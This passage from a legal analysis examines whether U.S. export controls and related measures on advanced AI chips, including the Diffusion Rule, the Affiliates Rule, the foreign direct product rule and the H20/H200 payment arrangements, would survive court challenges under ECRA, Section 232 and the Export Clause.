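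In the eviction case, the Supreme Court treated about $50 billion as economically significant, and the student loan plan would have cost about $430 billion. The early losses from the chip controls were well below both. At the 2025 rate, one company's lost sales of one product would total roughly $32 billion a year, which is close to the eviction figure. Del Terzo writes that the controls affected "hundreds of billions of dollars in commerce", without citing a source. That number would make more sense as an estimate of all the trade the rules touch than of the sales they prevented.

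These sums are not quite comparable. The loan figure was a cost to the Treasury, and the Court took the eviction figure from what Congress had spent on rental aid. Lost exports fall mainly on a few very large companies, and some of the chips that China cannot buy go to other customers. The eviction ban also intruded on landlord-tenant relations, which state law usually governs, while states have no comparable role in controlling exports. Even so, a court would probably find the chip controls as a whole significant enough to be a major question, because they affect one of the country's largest export industries and its most important foreign rivalry.

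The government has a stronger case on novelty than the size of the rule suggests. In the 1990s, the Commerce Department controlled exports of fast computers based on their operations per second, and TPP is a newer version of the same idea. In a 1997 defense law, Congress required companies to notify the department before selling computers above a set speed to certain countries, including China. BIS also put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015 over its supercomputers.

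The purpose of the controls changed. Presidents in the 1990s repeatedly raised the speed limits as ordinary computers improved, so most commercial buyers could eventually get the computers they wanted. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A threshold that stays at 4,800 while chips improve covers more of the market every year. A challenger could argue that BIS had used an old tool to hold back an entire foreign industry, which no earlier administration had tried with China since trade opened in the 1970s.

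That argument has some force, but it describes a larger use of a familiar power. BIS still requires licenses for exports of listed goods, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency in the power plant case changed the kind of thing it regulated. Only the control on U.S. persons made a comparable change, extending from people who knowingly helped a weapons program to people who worked at a commercial factory.

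If a court found a major question, ECRA would probably still count as clear authorization for the controls on chips and machines, because its wording fits them closely. A challenger would do better to rely on the act's limits, especially the duty to consider the effect on the American economy before imposing controls.

In its 2022 notice, BIS discussed military effects at length and predicted 1,700 more license applications a year, but it did not estimate lost sales, which left it somewhat vulnerable to challenge. Companies complained about this omission and about the lack of consultation. In 2023, BIS agreed that economic input was important and replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees. It said it had needed to act quickly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

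Other companies argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should have waited for U.S. allies, because ECRA gives preference to controls that several countries adopt together and because foreign suppliers could otherwise replace American ones. BIS answered that ECRA allows the United States to act first when security requires it, and that it had used a "scalpel approach". That phrase understates the reach of the rule, which covers most of the advanced chip trade with the world's second-largest economy. These objections concern how well BIS used its power, so they would matter more in an ordinary lawsuit over the agency's reasoning, which ECRA mostly rules out, than in a dispute over whether Congress granted that power.

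### What Congress has done since

When Congress knows about a program and builds on it, a court may conclude that Congress accepts the executive's view of its authority. Lawyers call this ratification. If Congress instead keeps a decision for itself, that suggests the executive never had the authority or should no longer have it. The two major chip laws of the period contain some evidence of each.

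The CHIPS and Science Act provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training in the United States. Biden signed it on August 9, 2022, two months before the export rule, so Congress could not have been approving that rule. But the act shows that Congress regarded advanced chips as a security matter. It also bars companies that take the subsidies from greatly expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. The government would argue that the export controls served the same policy. A challenger would argue that Congress had just considered how to slow China's chip industry and chosen conditions on subsidies over a ban on sales.

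The absence of this power from the CHIPS Act is weak evidence for a challenger, because Congress had passed ECRA four years earlier and had no need to grant the same power again. The Act is also weak evidence for the government, because a decision to subsidize chip factories in the United States has little bearing on whether an engineer needs a license to repair a machine in China.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is more relevant, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, after the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. In the version Khawam describes, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China and several other countries, and Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The department would have to refuse every license for more powerful chips. The Congressional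 Research Service describes the House bill as even stricter, allowing no license for the covered chips unless Congress votes to approve it.

The Senate version is milder. It would continue the ban on exporting the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks. Before licensing exports of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorized users access the chips remotely. Banks presents the bill as writing President Trump's own restrictions into law.

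In July 2026 Congress began moving the bill and two related ones into the annual defense bill, which Beijing protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200. The bill was not yet law, but by December 8 the House's text of the defense bill included all three, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

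The government can make a good ratification argument from this history. Every version of the bill rests on the assumption that the Commerce Department already has authority to license advanced chips, and legislators complain that the administration has used that authority too leniently. In the power plant and student loan cases, Congress had declined to pass measures like the ones the executive then adopted by itself. Here Congress has considered making the executive's controls stricter, which gives little reason to think it believes they are illegal.

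The challenger's argument is that Congress reserved part of the decision for itself. Treating chip sales like arms sales, with notice to Congress and a chance to object, would suggest that legislators consider these exports too important for the executive to handle alone. Congress did something similar in 1998, when it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter system for weapons, after concerns that satellite exports had passed technology to China.

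Ratification seems the better reading for chips. The satellite law and the AI OVERWATCH Act both limit the executive's freedom to permit exports without casting doubt on its power to forbid them. But courts give little weight to bills that have not passed, and one committee's vote is not an act of Congress. Until the President signs the defense bill, the government should treat this history only as support for its reading of ECRA.

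If the bill becomes law, a major questions challenge to the ban on the most powerful chips would be almost hopeless, because Congress would have imposed the ban itself. The bill would do less to protect the rest of the 2022 rule, because a law about chip exports would not by itself show that Congress had approved the control on U.S. persons. When the 18 months ended, a challenger might argue that Congress had wanted the ban to expire. The government would reply that ECRA predates the ban and would remain in force after it ended.

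### Civilian chips and the President's own powers

Del Terzo makes the strongest published argument that the chip controls are at risk. He follows Justice Gorsuch's approach in the tariff case. Because he thinks Congress alone has power over civilian exports, he concludes that the controls on civilian chips depend entirely on ECRA. He compares the controls to the tariffs because in both cases the President used a broad statute to take an unprecedented step with enormous effects on the domestic economy.

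He concedes that where chips have clear military uses, the powers of Congress and the President may "genuinely overlap", which would make the tariff ruling a less useful guide. He also argues that the government in the tariff case tried to derive a taxing power from words about regulating imports, whereas ECRA describes the kind of action that BIS took. He concludes that restrictions on outbound investment are easier to attack than civilian export controls, which he calls "more contested".

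The second concession damages his argument more than the first. If ECRA clearly authorizes a license requirement for chips, the President does not need any power of his own, and it doesn't matter that the buyers are civilians. Gorsuch's approach still allows Congress to delegate its power over foreign commerce in clear words.

The government would reply that separating civilian from military chips is unworkable, because the owner of an H200 can switch it from one use to the other without moving it. On this view, a rule covering only sales to the Chinese army would fail because the army could get chips from a civilian company. The government could also cite Justice Kavanaugh's view that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, but only two other justices joined his dissent.

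The administration weakened the factual side of this reply in January 2026, when BIS began to consider H200 exports to China case by case. According to Khawam, the new policy could let China buy nearly 900,000 chips of that class if their sellers certify that Chinese customers have safeguards against military use. A challenger would ask why BIS had to presume in 2022 that every civilian buyer was a military risk if it can now tell which ones are. The government could answer that it uses individual licensing to find out, and that ECRA lets it change its judgment about how much risk to accept. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have criticized the new policy and doubt that anyone can verify the certifications once the chips are in China. Their doubt helps the government, because it is a reason to think that the broader controls of 2022 were necessary.

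## Controls on foreign-made chips and on buyers in friendly countries

Foreign factories make most advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies can buy them through other countries. BIS has therefore used the foreign direct product rule to regulate chips that never enter the United States. It also tried to require a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, including to close allies, through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The foreign direct product rule stretches ECRA's wording about jurisdiction, while the worldwide license requirement has a weaker link to a foreign military. No court has ruled on whether ECRA authorizes either measure.

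### How a Korean chip comes under American law

Suppose a company in Seoul designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. The chip has no American parts, and no American worked on it. A data center in Shanghai wants to buy it.

BIS would first check the product, which qualifies because a TPP above 4,800 puts the chip in the most restricted part of entry 3A090. BIS would then check how the chip was made. The chip meets this condition if it, or a major component of the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Any equipment essential to production counts as a major component, even a testing machine. Nearly every advanced chip meets this condition because nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. Finally, BIS would check the destination. Until January 2025 the rule for advanced chips covered China and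 a few dozen other countries, and it now covers the whole world.

The Korean chip is therefore subject to the EAR, just as a chip made in Texas would be. Not every sale of an item subject to the EAR needs a license, but a sale of this chip to China does. The Korean company would have to apply to BIS for a license or give up the sale.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, and for about sixty years it applied mainly to military items, satellites and other goods the government had listed as sensitive. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to cut off Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, from foreign chips. If the buyer is Huawei or one of certain other listed companies, the Entity List version of the rule covers almost anything a foreign factory makes with the specified American technology, because it has no test for the type of product.

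The rule can reach even ordinary products. Seagate, a maker of computer storage, sold Huawei hard drives that fall into the least-controlled category, EAR99. The sales needed a license because Seagate had used machines that were themselves products of controlled American technology to coat the disks. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more versions of the rule, including some for chipmaking equipment.

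### What is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States"?

ECRA's main grant of power covers "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but the act does not say when a foreign-made product meets that description. A challenger would argue that the phrase refers to jurisdiction the country already has and does not let BIS create more. The United States plainly has jurisdiction over a chip in California, but it is harder to explain how a machine's American origins give it jurisdiction over a hard drive in Singapore whose disks the machine coated. If jurisdiction passes from a machine to whatever the machine makes, it could keep passing from product to product with no obvious end.

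A challenger gets some help from the *Charming Betsy* canon, named after an 1804 case, under which courts try to read an ambiguous statute so that it does not conflict with international law. Under international law, a country may normally regulate conduct on its territory and conduct by its own nationals. It may also forbid some conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens its security. That exception easily covers a ban on selling AI chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory, but it is a poor fit for a ban on selling a Japanese office printer to a Chinese phone company, especially if BIS would let almost anyone else buy the printer.

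The challenger could add that, under ECRA, controls the United States adopts alone should be limited to protecting "specific" security and foreign policy interests. If Congress had meant to regulate much of the world's electronics trade, it would probably have said so more directly.

The government replies that the act expressly covers reexports between foreign countries and transfers within them, including by foreign persons. This rebuts the usual presumption that American statutes apply only within the United States. But it doesn't settle which foreign-made goods the act covers, because sending an American-made chip from Taiwan to China is also a reexport.

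Past practice gives some support for reading ECRA to cover foreign-made products. The foreign direct product rule was almost sixty years old when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and Congress kept the existing regulations in force. The 1979 export act had also used similar words about jurisdiction. Congress is very unlikely to have thought those words excluded all foreign-made products.

But foreign governments had objected to broad uses of the power. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan barred foreign companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments called the ban unlawful, and some ordered their companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted it five months later. The government can cite this episode to show that Presidents claimed the power long before the dispute over Huawei, though a challenger can respond that it left the limits of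 the power unsettled.

History supports the rule for advanced chips much better than the Entity List version. The chip rule keeps the old structure because BIS has identified the product itself as dangerous. No version in force in 2018 covered nearly everything a particular company might buy, so Congress could not have approved such a version by keeping the old regulations. The military connection is also fairly strong for a fast AI chip going to China, but weak for a hard drive unless the buyer itself does military work.

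Even the weaker version would probably survive a civil suit in Washington, because an undefined phrase about jurisdiction is unlikely to count as a clear prohibition. A foreign company facing criminal charges would have a better chance of getting a court to decide what the phrase means.

### The Affiliates Rule

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the restrictions would cover any company in which listed parties held at least 50%, alone or together. The same test applied to owners on a separate list of military end users. If one listed company owned 30% of a German battery maker and another owned 20%, an American supplier would need a license to sell to it, even if BIS had never examined that company.

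Before this rule, BIS generally did not extend a listing to a legally separate subsidiary, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and try to buy through it. BIS borrowed the 50% test from the Treasury Department's sanctions rules. The change would have affected tens of thousands of companies. It would also have widened the foreign direct product rule, because the Entity List version of that rule would have applied to affiliates of the companies it covered.

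ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to list foreign persons "determined to be a threat". A challenger could argue that no one had determined that the German battery maker was a threat. Ownership is also a crude measure of control. A single listed shareholder with 49% might run a company and still fall below the threshold, while twenty with 2.5% each would together reach it but might have little influence.

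The government argues that a listed company can create subsidiaries faster than BIS can investigate them. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites both the agency's listing power and ECRA's catch-all clause. Preventing evasion of a restriction is a normal part of carrying it out, so the catch-all fits this rule better than it would a new program. The government would probably win on the rule as a whole, although a company with scattered listed shareholders might make a sympathetic challenger.

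### Trading a control for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. International Trade Insights (2025) reports that the Trump administration promised to suspend it for a year as part of a trade deal with China announced on November 1, 2025. China suspended its October 9 restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. Thompson Hine notes that the U.S. suspension covered affiliates in every country, not just China.

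In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule through January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months. The Affiliates Rule will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again.

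The bargaining may have affected individual listings too. An interagency panel approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing. BIS made no additions to the list in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

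A challenger would argue that the government does not trade away a control it needs for national security. The argument matters because ECRA allows controls only to the extent necessary, and courts defer most readily to the executive when security is really at stake.

But a control may have been necessary even though BIS could give it up for a while. Governments also give up useful weapons in arms-control treaties. In this case the United States got better access to rare-earth magnets, which are used in missiles and fighter aircraft, so the exchange had some military value. ECRA also lets the government use export controls for foreign policy. The 1934 arms embargo let the President decide when to lift it, and the Supreme Court did not consider that a defect.

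The bargain would matter more if judges could examine BIS's reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason appeared contrived. But the challengers in that case sued under the APA, which is mostly unavailable against export controls. In an ultra vires case, evidence of a trade motive would help a challenger only if the statute clearly forbade BIS from acting on that motive.

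In a major questions case, the bargain could make the government's security claims less convincing. The effect would probably be modest for the Affiliates Rule, which BIS tied to owners it had already found dangerous. It would be much greater for a control that BIS had adopted mainly to trade away later. The government would then have to argue that winning trade concessions counts as foreign policy under ECRA, a question the Esquel ruling did not decide.

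### A license for the whole world

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a license to send advanced AI chips to any country unless an exception applied. Companies had until May 15 to comply. The first two groups of countries in the table became known as Tier 1 and Tier 2, the names used in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

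| Destination | How BIS planned to treat advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Companies based there could buy without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions |
| Most other countries | Licenses generally available up to a national allocation, then a policy of denial |
| China, Macau and the other D:5 countries | A presumption of denial |

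Each country in the middle group would get 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H200s. BIS could double this if that country's government gave enough security assurances. A single buyer could also get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license.

Data center operators that passed a security review would have their own, larger allowances. Each could install 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H200s) in a country by the end of March 2025, and the limit would rise to about 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 H200s) in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep the operators' computing power in each country about a year behind that of the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

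Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for a broader approval to build data centers around the world. They would have to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside that group of countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies would also have to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

BIS also planned to control model weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that largely determine how an AI model responds. Exporting the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would require a license. BIS exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less capable than the best published one. It would review license applications for countries outside the partner group under a presumption of denial.

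BIS wrote another foreign direct product rule to cover models trained abroad. It treated a data center as a "plant" and the chips inside as major components, so the model's weights became the plant's product. A French company that trained a large enough model in Sweden on Taiwanese-made chips could have needed U.S. permission to send the weights to Brazil. This stretches a rule about factories far, although the weights would at least be the kind of technology that BIS had identified as dangerous.

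### From the Chinese army to a data center in Lisbon

BIS relied on ECRA's provisions on military potential, technological leadership and controls tailored to serious security threats. It said advanced models could help people build chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and improve military systems. It called limits on large clusters "a logical extension" of its earlier controls.

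ECRA's wording supports a license requirement for chips sent to Portugal just as well as for chips sent to China, because chips are items under the statute regardless of destination. The military link is much weaker for Portugal. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was keeping China from getting technology to modernize its armed forces. Portugal belongs to NATO, and BIS had no similar concern about its army. But Portugal was not among the 18 partners, so its data centers would have faced a national cap.

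A chip sale to Lisbon would threaten the United States only if the chips later reached a hostile country or someone stole or misused a model trained on them. The 2022 controls already relied on the possibility that a Chinese company would help China's military. The risk behind the Diffusion Rule also depends on chips or models crossing an international border and, usually, on someone breaking the law.

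BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where they needed no license. It believed there was some risk of diversion even in an allied country with strong export controls. AI model weights are even harder to protect than chips, because a thief can copy them in moments and nobody can reliably get them back. Diversion through friendly countries also predates AI. In the 1980s, the Bulgarian official Ognian Bozarov got American equipment through a Dutch company. ECRA covers reexports partly because controls on direct sales to an adversary do little if a friendly country can pass the goods along.

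The diversion argument justifies licenses, customer checks and reports better than it justifies national quotas, because a quota limits honest buyers as well as smugglers. BIS would also have let each buyer get about 1,700 H200s a year without a license, even though it had defended its earlier controls by arguing that small numbers of chips could help a hostile military. If diversion to China was the main danger, many small orders could be as worrying as one large data center. BIS did require certifications for these license-free orders and notice of the larger ones, which would have made smuggling somewhat harder.

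The quotas make more sense as a way to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and a few trusted countries. The government could defend this aim too, since ECRA says national security requires American technological leadership. But that part of the act mostly warns officials against controls that damage American companies' position. A challenger could argue that Congress cited leadership as a reason to restrain controls, and that BIS instead used it to justify rationing computing power among friendly countries.

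The Diffusion Rule would have been the best target for a major questions challenge of any chip control BIS had issued by then, because it covered nearly the whole world market and its quotas had no close precedent. The worldwide license requirement would still have had a good chance of surviving, because Congress clearly authorized BIS to license exports of items. The quotas for friendly countries would have been at considerably more risk if a challenger could avoid the ultra vires test.

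### From announcement to removal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" but did not remove the rule from the regulations.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announced non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, so the department had to submit it to Congress. The Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against it, partly because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA.

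The announcement also created doubt about an older control. Since 2023, BIS had required a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section of the regulations, and Holland & Knight (2026) reports that companies asked BIS whether it still applied. BIS said the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

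BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which also introduced controls on remote use of chips, states that BIS had never enforced the rule. No court had tested the rule. BIS kept the diversion argument but applied it more narrowly, adding a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

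The Diffusion Rule's quotas and its control on model weights are gone. Two other parts survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026): a license exception for companies that need the chips for development, manufacturing or storage, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

As a result, the Korean chip is subject to American export rules even if the buyer is a French company in Paris. An ordinary sale there needs no license, so the seller would struggle to show a court that the rule had injured it. That could change if BIS began requiring a license for sales to France.

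## Payments in exchange for H20 and H200 licenses

In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026, it set up a tariff to collect 25% on the more powerful H200. No court has ruled on either payment, but both are easier to challenge in court than the export controls themselves, because ECRA bans license fees, the Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the payments do nothing to keep chips from foreign militaries.

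### From 15% to 25%

Exports of the H20 to China had required a license since April 2025. In August President Trump said he would grant the licenses if Nvidia gave the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Dong quotes him as saying he would allow the exports but wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something".

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. He said the sales would help American companies stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, Reuters reported.

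The administration gave this plan legal form in two documents. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It imposes a 25% tariff on a narrow group of chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President act against imports that threaten national security. The proclamation does not mention China. The next day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of license applications for the H200 and similar chips, without mentioning the payment.

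### One shipment of H200s

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 1,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, and customs officials value them at $30,000 each, or $30 million in total. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips.

Nvidia must certify in its license application that no military user will get the chips or use them remotely, and that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. It must also show that the H200s it exports to China and Macau have no more than half the total computing power of those it has shipped to customers in the United States. To export 1,000 to China, for example, it must have shipped at least 2,000 to American customers.

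Nvidia then brings the chips to the United States for testing. The tariff applies to chips in two narrow bands of performance, and the H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, falls in the lower one, so Nvidia pays $7.5 million at customs. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the batch to confirm the chips' specifications, and if BIS grants the license, Nvidia ships the chips to Shanghai.

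Importers can often recover most of a tariff through a refund called drawback when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules this out. BIS also requires the testing to take place in U.S. customs territory, which excludes foreign-trade zones, where companies can normally hold imported goods without paying duty.

The same 1,000 chips would face very different treatment on other routes:

| Route | Tariff | BIS's policy on a license |
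|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to an American research laboratory | None | No export license needed |
| Taiwan to the United States, then to China | $7.5 million | Case-by-case review |
| Taiwan directly to China | None | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia therefore owes the tariff on the only route to China that offers a realistic chance of a license.

H200 sales to China began slowly. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no H200s had yet gone there (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). By late August Nvidia had shipped the first ones (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026). In November the company announced that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in one quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*,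 2026). If customs officials had valued all those chips at the sale price, the tariff would have raised about $600 million.

Nvidia also said it had stopped shipping the chips. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### The ban on license fees

Under 50 U.S.C. § 4815, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export license application. The H20 arrangement looks like a plain violation because Trump made the payment a condition of the license.

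The government could reply that Congress meant to ban charges for processing applications, whereas Nvidia would pay only after it had received a license and made a sale. But on that reading, BIS could avoid the ban by billing after it approved an application. The government could also argue that Nvidia agreed to the terms, but a company's consent cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld.

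The H200 arrangement is harder to judge because the payment is formally a tariff under a different statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that the fee ban's phrase "in connection with" could still cover the tariff, and that no court appears to have interpreted the ban. Trump announced the payment and the licenses as a single deal, and the documents implementing them took effect on the same day.

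In the government's defense, the Congressional Research Service points out that the tariff and the licenses may not cover exactly the same chips. Some H200s that stay in the United States might owe the tariff, while any that Nvidia made in the United States and sold to China would not. The proclamation gives the first point some support, because it exempts chips for American data centers only if the data centers need more than 100 megawatts of new power. An established bank that put H200s in a smaller data center might have to pay the tariff, unless it qualified for another exemption or the Commerce Secretary created one. The point about American-made chips matters only if someone makes H200s in the United States.

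The government could also argue that the tariff is not a payment for the license, because Nvidia owes it when the chips arrive in the United States and would owe it even if BIS then refused the license. In practice, though, Nvidia would have little reason to import chips meant for China unless it expected to get a license.

The fee ban is probably clear enough for a challenge to the H20 payments to meet the ultra vires standard. The challenger has the better reading of the ban for the H200 payments, but a judge could find the phrase "in connection with" too uncertain to make the violation clear.

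Dong argues that the payments are also taxes, which only Congress can impose. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges meant to raise revenue. The government might use this distinction to argue that the payments are taxes, not "fees", so ECRA's ban does not apply. For the H20, even if that argument avoided the ban, it would create another legal problem, because BIS has no power to tax. For the H200, the government would say that Section 232 gives it that power.

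### The power to adjust imports

Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976). In 1975, President Gerald Ford raised the license fees on imported oil to reduce the country's dependence on it. Eight states, ten utility companies and a congressman sued, arguing that Section 232 allowed only quotas.

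The Court ruled unanimously for the government. It saw no reason to let a President "adjust" imports by limiting their quantity but not by raising their price. One of the provision's sponsors had told the Senate in 1955 that it would cover tariffs and import taxes, and Congress had re-enacted the provision after President Richard Nixon used it to impose oil fees. The Court also rejected a nondelegation objection, because the President could act only after an official finding and only as far as necessary to remove the threat.

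But the justices called their ruling limited. They wrote that an import fee directly affects imports, and they did not decide that a President could take any action with "even a remote impact on imports".

President Jimmy Carter tested that limit in 1980 with a fee of ten cents a gallon on gasoline. Judge Aubrey Robinson blocked it, citing the steel seizure case, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Carter-oil import fee blocked by federal judge* (1980). The fee applied to gasoline made from both domestic and imported oil, and the government admitted that the fee would reduce imports only slightly. Robinson also found that Carter was using an import power to bypass Congress, which had refused to let him discourage driving with a gasoline charge. Congress then ended the program over Carter's veto, so no appeals court ruled on the merits.

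The H200 tariff is much closer to Ford's fee in form, because it applies only to imported goods and Nvidia pays it at the border, but its purpose creates a legal problem. Ford wanted to reduce oil imports, while the H200s bound for China enter the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggests a court might see the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The arrangement also resembles Carter's in one respect, since Congress had forbidden license fees and the administration used an import law to collect something very similar.

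The administration's stated reasons for the tariff do not fit these chips well. Trump found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence endangers its defense industry. Chips that spend only a few days in an American laboratory before going to China do not add to that dependence. The tariff also excludes Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips, which the country imports too. Trump announced the 25% charge two weeks before Lutnick sent him the report meant to justify it.

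Justice Department lawyers said in *The President's Power to Impose a Fee on Imported Oil* (1982) that the President could put a fee on foreign oil. But they advised him not to justify it by the revenue it would raise, because a court might then conclude that the fee was "not truly intended by the President" to adjust imports. Yet Trump, in a remark that Dong quotes, described the H200 deal as giving the country a quarter of the chips' dollar value.

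The government still has a reasonable defense. In the 1976 case, the Supreme Court recognized that the use of an imported product, as well as its quantity, can threaten national security. Lutnick found such a threat when imported AI chips do not help build the American supply chain, and chips passing through to China fit that description. The tariff also gives Nvidia a reason to make its export chips in the United States, where the tariff would not apply. The proclamation describes the tariff as a first step, with broader ones to follow after trade negotiations, which could explain its narrow scope. Courts have usually deferred to Presidents on such judgments, although the Congressional Research Service notes that *Loper Bright* may have made them less inclined to do so.

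A judge would probably uphold the tariff under Section 232 if they looked mainly at its form, but might not if they asked why the chips had come to the United States at all.

### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. It limits Congress as well as the President, so even a clear statute could not authorize an export tax.

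The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. It struck down taxes on export shipping documents and on insurance for the goods' voyage because these were so closely tied to exporting. But it let the government collect ordinary income tax from a company whose business was mostly exports. A general tax is lawful if it does not single out goods because they are meant for export.

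The Export Clause may not cover the H20, which goes to China directly from Taiwan. Dong writes that some cases limit the clause to goods leaving the United States, though the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The administration routed the H200s through the United States, which gave it a tariff statute to rely on but also gave challengers a much better argument that the payment is an export tax.

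The government's main reply is that Nvidia pays when the chips enter the United States, not when they leave. It would again point out that some chips that stay in the country might owe the tariff, and that American-made exports would not. It could also call the lack of a refund on exported chips routine, because Trump's Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminum also deny such refunds, known as drawback.

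These replies would be fairly weak if nearly all the tariff revenue came from chips bound for China. Customs records would show whether it did. A court would have trouble accepting that a tariff applies to imports in general if the only importers paying it had brought in chips to re-export them.

The government may charge exporters a user fee for a service they receive, but defending the tariff as a user fee would probably fail because the amount depends on the chips' value. The tariff on a $60 million shipment would be twice the tariff on a $30 million shipment, even if the laboratory did the same testing on both. The testing does not explain the tariff either, since the laboratory is independent and collects its own fees.

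### A payment without a military purpose

The government can give security reasons for the license decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Critics think the sales will help China's military, but Congress gave BIS the job of weighing that kind of risk.

Nvidia's payment does not make an H200 any less useful for designing missiles. The government could argue that the charge discourages sales to China, but BIS already caps the number of chips that can be sold there, and Trump presented the revenue as a benefit. A court could therefore strike down the payment requirement without questioning any assessment of the Chinese military.

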